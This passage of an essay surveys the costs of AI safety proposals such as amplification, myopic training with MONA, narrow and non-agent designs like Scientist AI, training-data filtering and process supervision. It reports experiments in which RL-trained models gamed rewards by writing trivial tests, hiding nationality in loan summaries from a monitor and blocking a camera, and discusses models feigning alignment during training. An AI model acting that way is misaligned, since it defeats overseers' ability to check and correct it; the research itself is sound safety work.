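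R1-Zero had also learned from an enormous amount of human text during pretraining, so its success doesn't show how much of its ability came from reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in early 2023 that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities a model already has, partly because pretraining used the vast majority of the compute. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) gives evidence for this view. Models did better on the first attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models solved more problems when both were given many attempts. If reinforcement learning had taught the models to solve new kinds of problem, the trained versions should usually have stayed ahead even with many attempts.

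Reinforcement learning may do more than draw out abilities the pretrained model already has. When the answer is a short number, some of the original model's successes over many attempts may be lucky guesses, which would make it look more capable than it is. AlphaGo Zero had no pretrained ability to draw out, so reinforcement learning can create new ability in some settings. Whether it does so in language models may depend on the task and on how long developers continue the training.

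How this dispute is resolved determines which cost the imitator faces. Suppose the original model solves a problem in one of every 500 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in two. Someone with a reliable automatic checker could get the same solution from the original model, but would need about 500 attempts on average instead of two. The imitator's inference cost would then be about 250 times as high. If reinforcement learning has instead created an ability that the original model lacks entirely, the imitator faces a performance ceiling, and sampling more answers won't help. Even when the original model has the ability, the imitator can face much the same limit if nobody can check the answers, because nobody can then tell which of the 500 is correct.

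### Amplification

Amplification is meant to raise the limit that imitating humans puts on a model's performance, while still using human demonstrators. In the imitative version Hubinger describes, a human breaks a difficult question into smaller ones, with copies of the model as assistants, and the model learns to produce the team's combined answer directly. Each round uses the improved model as the assistant.

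Suppose the first model imitates a person working alone, and in each round the human asks the latest model ten smaller questions. After one round, the new model imitates a person with ten human assistants. After two, each assistant has ten of their own, and after six, the model imitates a tree of about 1.1 million people. The limit of this process is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), Christiano's name for a tree of people who can each consult further trees of the same kind. Training one model to match so much work could take a lot of resources, and the model has to compress the work greatly to be practical.

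The safety argument is that people do all the thinking in the tree, and developers can control who those people are and how they work. This doesn't guarantee safety, because people in the tree could pursue a harmful policy by accident or on purpose, and ideas might spread through it because they are persuasive rather than true.

Performance depends on whether people can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. Hubinger notes that only the people who provide the training data need this ability, and they can receive training first. Some large tasks are easy to divide. For example, to find contradictions in a contract with 1,000 clauses, a person could ask assistants to compare every pair, which would take about 500,000 small comparisons. Judging a difficult chess position might be harder to divide, because a grandmaster may not be able to turn a feeling that the position is bad into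 questions a weaker player could answer.

Errors can also accumulate in the tree, as they do in a long sequence of actions. Suppose each person at the bottom answers correctly 99% of the time. A person one level up needs ten correct answers and has a 1% chance of combining them wrongly, so the combined answer is correct about 90% of the time. One level higher, the figure falls to about 33%. People can reduce these errors by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the results, but each check adds work. A task that can be broken down in principle may therefore still be impractical, unless the people in the tree can catch mistakes before passing them upward.

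Another version of amplification trains the model to give answers that the human and assistants approve of, instead of training it to imitate them. This version depends less on human demonstrations, because the human and assistants can approve of an answer that nobody in the tree would have written.

### How competitive are predictive models?

Hubinger and colleagues proposed getting useful work from advanced language models by treating them purely as predictors. A developer might ask a model to predict the paper that a team of alignment researchers would write after a year of work. The developer would ask it to predict only humans, perhaps ones with some technological help, because predicting what a dangerous AI would write could itself be dangerous.

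They expected little extra training cost, since the leading language models already seemed to be predictors and developers would mainly have to choose prompts more carefully. This assumes that a model is still a predictor after fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning turns models into something else, developers would have to stop using that training or change it substantially, which would make the proposal harder to implement competitively.

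They accepted a ceiling on performance. They hoped a predictor could do anything a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. This would be slightly superhuman compared with an individual worker, but it would still limit the approach as models improved. They also hoped that the first models powerful enough to transform society would stay below the ceiling, and that people could use them to help align later models.

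A predictor might do worse than an unrestricted rival even below that level, partly because it uses some of its capacity to predict unimportant details, such as which of two synonyms a writer will choose. Hubinger and colleagues expected this loss to be small, partly because a precise prompt can settle many such details. They worried more about step-by-step reasoning, because people divide problems in ways that suit human strengths, while a rival could learn to divide them in ways that suit its own. Developers could tell the predicted humans to plan around an AI's strengths, but this would make the model more likely to predict a world that contains powerful AI, which the approach tries to avoid. Imitation causes a problem even for an ordinary assistant, because a model that accurately predicts a helpful human will claim to be human.

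Critics doubt that the approach can compete with reinforcement learning or ordinary fine-tuning. The safety case depends on developers knowing what their prompt makes the model predict, which is hard to determine. If they try many prompts and keep whichever gives the best results, they are optimising for good outputs without understanding why those outputs are good, much as in reinforcement learning. A model might also detect that it is an AI and start predicting the work of a weaker AI, which could sharply reduce its performance.

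The critics add that larger models may not be a good way to make up the difference. Suppose today's best model could make safety research ten times faster after reinforcement learning, but a pure predictor would have to be two generations more advanced to help as much. The safe developer would need more compute and time, and would end up with a larger model that could be more dangerous than the one it avoided using. Supporters reply that developers will probably build the larger models anyway, and that reinforcement learning may become riskier as models become more capable. These are good reasons to study how to use powerful predictors safely, but they don't make predictors competitive, because a rival could apply reinforcement learning to the same larger model and might still get more out of it.

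## Myopic objectives

A developer who uses reinforcement learning can still restrict what the system learns to plan for. Ordinary RL reinforces an action if it leads to reward later, so the system learns to set up future rewards. A myopic system chooses each action by a near-term standard and ignores later consequences. In Hubinger's proposals, the standard might be how closely an answer matches the one HCH would give, or how much a human approves of it.

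The near term can be a single step or a whole episode. A step is one action, such as a chess move, and an episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game. A chess program with per-episode myopia might sacrifice its queen to win twenty moves later, but it wouldn't lose on purpose to get a weaker opponent in the next game. With per-step myopia, it would sacrifice the queen only if the move itself scored well.

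### Why myopia might prevent deception

Alignment researchers worry that a system with the wrong goal might behave well during training so that its developers deploy it unchanged, and then pursue that goal. A myopic system, which gives no weight to later episodes, has no reason to give up something now for a later benefit. Hubinger hoped that developers could check for myopia rather than for deception itself, because a deceptive model may hide its reasoning. He expected per-episode myopia to be harder to verify than per-step myopia, since giving weight to consequences until the episode ends and none afterwards may be a much less natural behaviour.

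Myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic model, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge in *MONA*, a blog post about their work on myopic training at Google DeepMind. A model might think about its goals in the middle of a task and choose a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them, even though training wouldn't have rewarded it for doing so. A myopic system can also mislead people within one step, for instance by telling a user what they want to hear.

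### What a short horizon costs

Suppose an action costs 1 now and returns 5 after ten steps. An agent that writes software might face this choice when it could tidy up some messy code before adding to it. Developers often train agents with a discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so the net value of the action is

5γ¹⁰ − 1

The agent takes the action at γ = 0.9, where the return is worth 1.74, but skips it at γ = 0.8, where the return is worth 0.54. The decision changes at about 0.85. A fully myopic agent, with γ = 0, skips the action however large the return.

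Partial discounting is a weak safeguard because a large enough reward can outweigh the delay. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, an agent would give up one unit of reward now for any return above about 9.3 units ten steps later. A fixed horizon is stricter, since an agent that counts only the next five steps ignores a reward of any size at step ten.

An overseer can restore some of the lost planning by scoring how promising each action looks. If the overseer expects the full return of 5, the action scores 4 overall and even a fully myopic agent takes it. If the overseer sees only a 30% chance of the return, the action scores 0.5, which is still enough. But if the overseer can't see how the action would help, it scores −1 and the agent learns to skip it. The agent may know that the action would lead to the return, but its training gives it no reason to use that knowledge. The overseer's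 foresight therefore limits the agent's long-term planning.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this arrangement, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step t, ordinary RL trains the agent to maximise the expected value of

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

where r is the reward. MONA trains it to maximise

r_t + A_t

where A_t is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, developers can cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and then run the usual training update.

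MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want, and in the multi-step kind, an early action, such as blocking a sensor, sets up a later one. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't reinforce the early action, so the early action has to look good to the overseer by itself. An overseer who doesn't recognise the trick can still discourage it, as long as blocking a sensor looks like an odd way to do the job.

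The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, had two steps per episode, and gave both methods the same rewards.

In Test-driven Development, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned reward for the share of tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was typically writing one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged, while the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list.

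In Loan Applications, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to base its decision on the tone. Its score fell sharply when the researchers switched only the nationality, but the switch made little difference to the MONA model.

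Camera Dropbox is a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. The simulated overseer knew how to do the task properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final reward-hacking rates from DeepMind's released data of 91.5% for the agent trained with ordinary RL and 0% for the MONA agent.

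| Environment | Observed reward | Intended performance |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven Development | Higher with ordinary RL | Higher with MONA, on separate high-quality tests |
| Loan Applications | Near the maximum of 1 with ordinary RL; about 0.4 with MONA | MONA came close to the best possible score without nationality; ordinary RL relied on nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Higher with ordinary RL, which scored with both boxes | Intended behaviour 99.9% of the time with MONA and 7.7% with ordinary RL |

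MONA earned less reward in every case, but it didn't lose performance competitiveness, because the reward it missed came from behaviour nobody wanted. Someone choosing between the two coding models would prefer the one trained with MONA, because its code works.

MONA loses performance when the reward measures exactly what people want. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably have scored it badly, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would struggle to find such a move. They say that MONA will "almost by definition" earn less reward than ordinary RL, and they don't recommend it for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct reward hacking in them. They propose it for much more capable systems, where a strategy that no human understands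 might be brilliant or disastrous.

MONA can still do better than imitation. The MONA paper proves that if each action's approval score is the reward an expert could expect to earn after it, a perfectly trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. The agent can compare every available action, including ones the expert wouldn't have considered, and choose the one that leaves the expert best placed. If the score instead assumes the best possible play from then on, the agent is optimal, but an overseer who could supply that score would already know the value of every position.

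### How much depends on the overseer

The coding result may be partly due to the model that scored the tests. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that this model probably gave comprehensive tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Filan pointed out that in such a version trivial tests would have scored as well as good ones in the first step, so the result would have depended on which kind the model writing them happened to produce. Lindner replied that a human judge would also find ten identical tests strange, and that even a slightly higher score for good tests would be enough. His reply seems reasonable for hacks that look odd, but it is less reassuring if a system can make the first step of a hack look sensible.

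The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection in 2020. An overseer who scores an action has to imagine what will follow, and the agent can learn to exploit mistakes in that imagined future. In the example Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes the opening paragraph of a book that will become pro-AI propaganda, and the overseer approves because the book seems likely to sell. The agent then plans for the long term after all, aiming for whatever looks good to the overseer. This could reduce performance as well as safety. Hubinger notes that a model trained on approval might produce ideas that sound convincing but don't work, and that if their faults take long to appear, the method will look more competitive than it is.

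Basing approval on what actually happens after each action can bring reward hacking back. In Loan Applications, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in its decisions. Approval therefore has to depend on predicted results rather than observed ones, which rules out several cheap ways of automatically generating feedback for each step.

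Heath tried replacing the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers trained to distinguish intended behaviour from hacking. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that the method stayed safe. The low success rate is also weak evidence of a performance ceiling, because the run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might have raised the success rate, or it might have led the agent to start hacking.

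### Giving up per-step myopia

Hubinger's comparison of two forms of amplification shows what developers might gain from a longer horizon. Approval-based amplification replaces imitation with human approval. Each answer is a single step, so the model can be fully myopic. In recursive reward modelling, a human, helped by earlier models, judges the agent's behaviour over a series of actions. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model that predicts the human's judgment, then train the agent to maximise the predicted reward.

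Both methods need only human feedback, not demonstrations. Recursive reward modelling might be more competitive to train on long tasks, because RL can credit earlier actions for a late success. It might also be more competitive on performance, because the agent can learn long-term strategies that wouldn't earn short-term approval.

In exchange, developers may lose the ability to verify per-step myopia. They might still be able to verify per-episode myopia, which would allow planning within a task but rule out plans that extend beyond it. If they can't, models that help one another might compete to steer the final answer in different directions, which Hubinger thinks could damage performance as well as safety. He adds that myopia could also help performance in an amplification scheme, where a non-myopic model might give simpler, less useful answers to make the human who consults it easier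 to predict.

### What current agents would lose

AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that long-horizon RL can produce abilities beyond human foresight, since the reward for an opening move came only at the end of the game. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct final answers, is weaker evidence against myopia than it may appear. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending only when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. A long solution to a mathematics problem can therefore be a single step, so MONA would barely change DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

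Myopic objectives would mainly disadvantage agents that act many times and see results in between, such as those that browse the web or run code. Developers increasingly train language models with multi-step RL, which suggests that they expect it to help, but doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on giving early actions credit for later results. The MONA experiments don't show this either, because their language-model tasks had only two steps. The researchers found it too hard to design longer tasks in which hacking would be easy to see.

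A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues considered an agent that books a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approved a click on the menu link, the agent could go back at the next step, and the overseer would approve of that too. The commenter expected an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. Most steps in such a task are easy for a person to judge, so the limit that the overseer's judgment puts on performance may not matter much. It would matter more in research or business strategy, where even experts often can't tell which early steps will lead to good results.

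### Cheaper training, weaker planning

Myopic training with approval could take fewer resources than ordinary RL. In a task of 100 steps with a reward only at the end, ordinary RL must infer the value of 100 actions from one number. An overseer who scores every step provides 100 numbers, each about a single action. If the scores are accurate, the agent should need fewer attempts, and the training overhead k could be below 1. But the overseer's judgments also take work, which could range from a quick rating to a research project.

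But k becomes infinite for strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. More training can't raise this performance ceiling, because it only makes the agent better at choosing what the overseer approves of. A developer who tested the method on ordinary tasks could find it cheaper to train and just as capable, and discover the ceiling only on tasks that needed unfamiliar plans.

Developers can raise the limit on the agent's performance by improving the overseer. They could ask the agent to explain its actions, or base approval on a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in such a market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

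The alternative is to lengthen the agent's horizon. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon compensated for inaccurate approval, but once it was long enough, the agent began to block the camera. When the researchers changed the environment so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without hacking. They knew how many steps the hack required, but developers of a real system would have to guess, and if they guessed cautiously they would lose some useful planning.

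## Restricting a system to one domain

A myopic system gives up long-term planning but can still work on any subject. Developers can also restrict what a system knows about, or give it no way to act. A system that knows little about people would probably struggle to manipulate them, and one that only answers questions can't carry out a plan by itself. But these restrictions rule out whole categories of work, and extra training can't restore that work while the restrictions stay in place. They therefore mainly reduce performance competitiveness, and how much that matters depends on whether people mainly want advanced AI for the work these systems can still do.

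| Design | What developers leave out | Work it suits | Work it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Knowledge of people | Mathematics, protein folding, materials | Management, teaching, alignment research |
| Microscope AI | Any action by the system | A small number of important human decisions | Large numbers of small decisions, physical control |
| Narrow reward modelling | Everything outside one domain | One job that people can judge | Jobs that cross domains |
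| AI services | A single general agent | Tasks that people can divide among services | Tasks that resist division |
| Scientist AI | Goals, actions, and memory between questions | Forecasts, hypotheses, experiment design, checking other systems | Independent work, unless someone builds an agent around it |

### How the narrow designs work

In STEM AI, as Hubinger describes it, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. This doesn't guarantee safety, because a model that reasons only about technical problems could still design another model that reasons about other things. In 2020 Hubinger left open how competitive STEM AI would be to train, because that depends on how well machine learning handles hard technical problems compared with language.

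In microscope AI, developers train an ordinary predictor on data they want to understand, confirm that it only predicts and does not search for ways to achieve something, and then study its internals to find out what it has learned. Suppose a network learns to predict which patients will develop a disease, and researchers find that it relies on a combination of blood markers nobody had noticed. Doctors could use that discovery without having the network treat anyone. Hubinger expected the predictor to be easy to train, given the success of models like GPT-2, but how hard it is to extract the predictor's knowledge depends on how good transparency tools become. It is also unclear whether a pure predictor can exist, because a model that can predict the best action for someone in a given situation may have to search for that action.

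In narrow reward modelling, as in recursive reward modelling, developers train an agent to maximise a predicted human judgment. But they confine the agent to one domain, and the judges get no help from earlier models. The agent also learns to halt when a situation looks too different from its training. The drawback is that a person then has to deal with the unfamiliar cases.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests that people could get general capability from many separate AI services, each with a limited task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together, the services could cover most of the economy, so this design gives up much less than STEM AI does. But somebody has to divide each large job and pass information between the parts, and a general rival can skip that work. Drexler doesn't predict a world without agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately,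 I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has gone furthest in developing the idea of a system that doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two components. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, breaks agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to affect the world. It wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Unlike STEM AI, a Scientist AI can study people, so its developers could use it for safety research.

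Bengio and colleagues propose using an AI system for scientific research without making it an agent. The system would suggest experiments, and people would carry them out. It would favour experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories. If two equally likely theories predict the same result, the experiment gives no information about which is correct. If one theory gives a positive result a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the experiment provides on average about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to decide between them. The system can learn to propose informative experiments by simulating outcomes, without trial and error in the real world.

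Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the training method more definite in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would first convert the training data so that most text appears as a record that someone made a claim, not as a fact. The predictor then has to explain why people write what they do, rather than imitate them. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, this process is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require coordinated false answers to many questions, but predictors that give such answers are rare among all possible ones, and training doesn't favour them. The result doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes from a lack of data, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

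LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes from this work that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Honesty may make the same predictor both more accurate and safer, but that doesn't show that the predictor could compete with an unsafe rival. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competitive predictions depend on separate assumptions. The paper lists requirements for the data conversion but gives no finished algorithm, so the cost of converting the data is unknown. It could be considerable, because all the training text has to be converted, whereas a rival can use the text more or less as it is.

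LawZero is still far from building a frontier system. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero raised an initial US$30 million and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. According to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, it had about 40 staff and no settled product in July 2026, and was seeking federal money, partly for compute. LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA later that month. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

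The first product is meant to be a guardrail, which would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Because an agent still does the work, a guardrail avoids most of the performance lost by leaving out agency, but it also brings back the agent's risks. It could be expensive to train, too. Bengio said, as reported in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors and would need training at the scale of current frontier systems. If it cost as much to train as the agent, a developer who paid for both would have a training overhead of about 2. Several developers could each pay less by sharing one guardrail.

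### Is science enough?

A restricted system could still be performance-competitive if people want AI most for science. Hubinger thinks the economic benefits of solving problems such as protein folding could easily exceed those of any other form of advanced AI. New technology might also give the developer a decisive strategic advantage, and therefore the time and money to align more general systems carefully. Some AI company leaders also emphasise research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about AI curing all diseases and solving energy, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may "surpass everything else".

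Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett collected these remarks to dispute them in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They use US data from 1988 onwards, when labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Private research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public research contributed about the same amount. Research therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from investment in equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a system that can do ordinary jobs has a much larger market than one that can only do research.

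They add that firms capture only part of the value of their research, because other people also benefit from the discoveries. A science system might therefore be worth a great deal to society but earn its developer much less than a general assistant would, leaving less money for the next training run.

Erdil and Barnett's argument has limits. Growth figures leave out much of what people value about medicine, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than the extra output of the people it saved. They also accept that automating all research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. And a developer with a single decisive technology could have a strategic advantage even if its rivals earned more. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a company that depends on sales than to a government project with a specific technical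 aim.

Data on how people use AI also suggest that science is a small part of demand. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's study of the consumer versions, found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Anthropic's Economic Index for September 2025 classed 7.2% of Claude use as scientific tasks, up from 6.3% in an earlier sample, and about 36% as coding. STEM AI might manage some of the coding, but coding often requires understanding what users want.

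These figures count conversations, so a request for a dinner recipe has the same weight as one that helps a chemist find a drug. They also reflect what current chatbots do well and who has access to them. They are reasonable evidence that a science-only system would lose most of today's customers, but weak evidence about how much of AI's eventual value it would give up.

### Whether science can do without people

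A commenter on Hubinger's proposals doubted that anyone could build a useful STEM AI. They conjectured that interesting science requires a human perspective, so such an AI would either model people after all or be bad at science.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produces valuable results without any information about people, because scientists chose the problem, stated it precisely and could check the answers against laboratory measurements. Other research is harder to separate from people. A system that looks for a better antidepressant needs some information about what patients feel and report, and one that plans a research programme needs some information about which results would be useful.

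A system can be excellent at technical problems and still leave most of a medical scientist's work undone. Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for this job, and judged that only six require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Five of those six are teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, conferring with health officials and advising other professionals, which all involve knowing what other people understand or want. That leaves only standardising drug doses and procedures for a STEM AI. If all 14 tasks took equal time, a system that did all six instantly would make the scientist 1.75 times as productive, whereas one that did only the last instantly would raise productivity by about 8%. The tasks don't take equal time, though, and a STEM AI would do much better on a mathematician's list.

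Alignment research is a more serious omission. Hubinger points out that STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that can't help with it, because aligning AI with people requires thinking about people. STEM AI might even leave the world more vulnerable by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align. Developers could use STEM AI for projects that might help indirectly, such as simulating a human brain on a computer, but Hubinger is unsure whether this would work.

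### The pressure to add an agent

Microscope AI and Scientist AI can deal with topics involving humans, but they rely on people to act on what the systems learn. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that competition will push developers to remove people from this role. A "tool AI" gives information and leaves every action to a person, while an "agent AI" acts on its own.

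The first problem is speed. If human review takes up a fraction h of the time in some process, then making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by at most

1/h

Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. Improving the program can never make the system more than twice as fast. As the program gets faster, the overseer accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. The person may eventually reduce quality as well. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, people once added a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

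This argument has less force where decisions are rare and valuable. If a company spends six months deciding whether to build a factory, giving an executive an extra day to study a microscope AI's findings costs almost nothing. Some customers may also prefer a human decision-maker. The argument is much stronger for customer service or software maintenance, where paying for a person at every step could cost more than the work is worth.

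Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, what to look up and how long to think should learn more from the same resources. An agent can also choose not to act, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Scientist AI would recover some of this advantage by choosing informative experiments, but it would have to wait for people to perform them.

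One reply is that prediction on a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to produce intelligence, and that an agent may need only a small addition to a large predictor. If so, tools needn't be much more expensive to train than agents, but they would also be easier to turn into agents. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could do this with a Scientist AI by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. They leave this loop out for safety. A rival with an equally good predictor could add it at little cost and then sell the resulting agent to everyone who wanted the work done for them.

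STEM AI and narrow reward modelling face less of this pressure because they can include agents. A STEM AI could attempt a proof thousands of times without asking anyone, as long as it stayed within mathematics.

### Specialised and general systems in science

Narrow systems seem affordable to build. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that most AI models for science come from academic and government institutions, whereas industry dominates general-purpose AI. If universities can afford to build useful science models, training competitiveness may not be the main obstacle to narrow systems.

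But general systems are now competing for the same work. Stanford HAI also reports that Google's AI Co-Scientist, built on general-purpose Gemini models, had been validated in three biomedical areas. In *A bittersweet lesson in the learning*, amorehead noted that Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Fable had taken a clear lead in both accuracy and explanation quality on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark for uncovering unfamiliar physical laws. This result suggests that a narrow system may lose to a general one even on problems that have nothing to do with people. However, one leaderboard can't show that general models are better across science, and a protein-structure predictor does a very different job from a chatbot.

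A system restricted to one domain could perform worse there than a general model because general models attract far more investment, or because knowledge from outside the domain helps within it. A developer could make up for lower investment by spending more, which would make this disadvantage a training cost. The lack of outside knowledge would result from the restriction itself and could leave a permanent performance gap.

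Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could keep some of the benefits of breadth by training a powerful general system, still without agency, and using its outputs to teach a narrow model limited to the relevant field. The narrow model might then generalise better than one trained on that field alone. However, it would no longer be the cheap option, because the developer would have to pay for the general system first. The developer would also have to keep the general system safe and secure, even if customers only used the narrow one.

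### The measured cost of leaving knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the removal of a much smaller subject by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to training compute, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

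Anthropic reported similar work in 2025 on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks. In both cases, nearly all the lost performance was in the subject the developer wanted to remove. The overhead in *Deep Ignorance* was small enough that almost any developer with a lead could accept it.

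Another approach confines the knowledge to a part of the network that developers can remove. In gradient routing, developers reserve some parameters for a sensitive subject and let examples of that subject adjust only those parameters. They can delete these parameters after training, so one training run could produce a full version for trusted researchers and a restricted one for everyone else. However, part of the compute trains parameters that most users never benefit from, and the remaining network may lose some knowledge of neighbouring subjects if the separation is imperfect.

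These methods seem to add little cost partly because weapons are a tiny fraction of what people write about. STEM AI would require developers to remove information about people, who are the main subject of most text. Even a physics paper reveals something about how its authors reason, where they disagree and what they expect readers to know. A strict filter might leave mostly equations, measurements, formal proofs and simulations, so the developer would have to generate or collect much more such data to replace the text a rival gets at almost no cost. A looser filter would preserve more useful text, but the model could learn about people from what remained.

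## Requiring readable, checked reasoning

Developers who don't want to restrict what a system knows can instead try to keep its reasoning open to inspection. Modern language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought that people or other models can read. A developer could grade each step and reward only the sound ones, or train the model to write reasoning that is easy to check. The developer could also leave the reasoning out of the reward, so that training doesn't reward the model for disguising it.

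These requirements conflict. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks sound or clear, the model may learn to write whatever scores well, which makes the text weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. Developers therefore have to decide what they want the reasoning for, and how much competitiveness they give up depends heavily on that choice.

### Grading each step

Outcome supervision rewards a model only for its final result. Process supervision rewards the steps of its reasoning, so a right answer reached by a faulty method doesn't earn full reward. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

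They tried two forms of process supervision. In one, the model learned to imitate worked solutions that people had written. In the other, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of the model's own solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and later steps as incorrect. They used the resulting 9,856 labelled steps, from 1,560 solutions, to train a reward model that scores steps. An outcome-supervised reward model needed only the final answers, which a program could check.

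In each test, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | How the researchers picked an answer | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers, with five worked examples in the prompt | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
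| RL on final answers, with five worked examples in the prompt | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process-supervised reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on the outcome-supervised reward model | Outcome-supervised reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on the process-supervised reward model | Process-supervised reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

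Process supervision made little difference to the final answers, but it greatly reduced faulty reasoning behind correct answers. The estimates of faulty reasoning are noisy. The 12.4% figure would fall to 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and rise to 22.8% if one was enough.

The best result in the table used no step labels. Uesato and colleagues were surprised that their outcome-supervised reward model's predictions matched human judgments of the steps more closely than they matched the outcome labels used to train it. They warn that this may be specific to the dataset. In simple arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict wrong answers may also learn to detect wrong steps.

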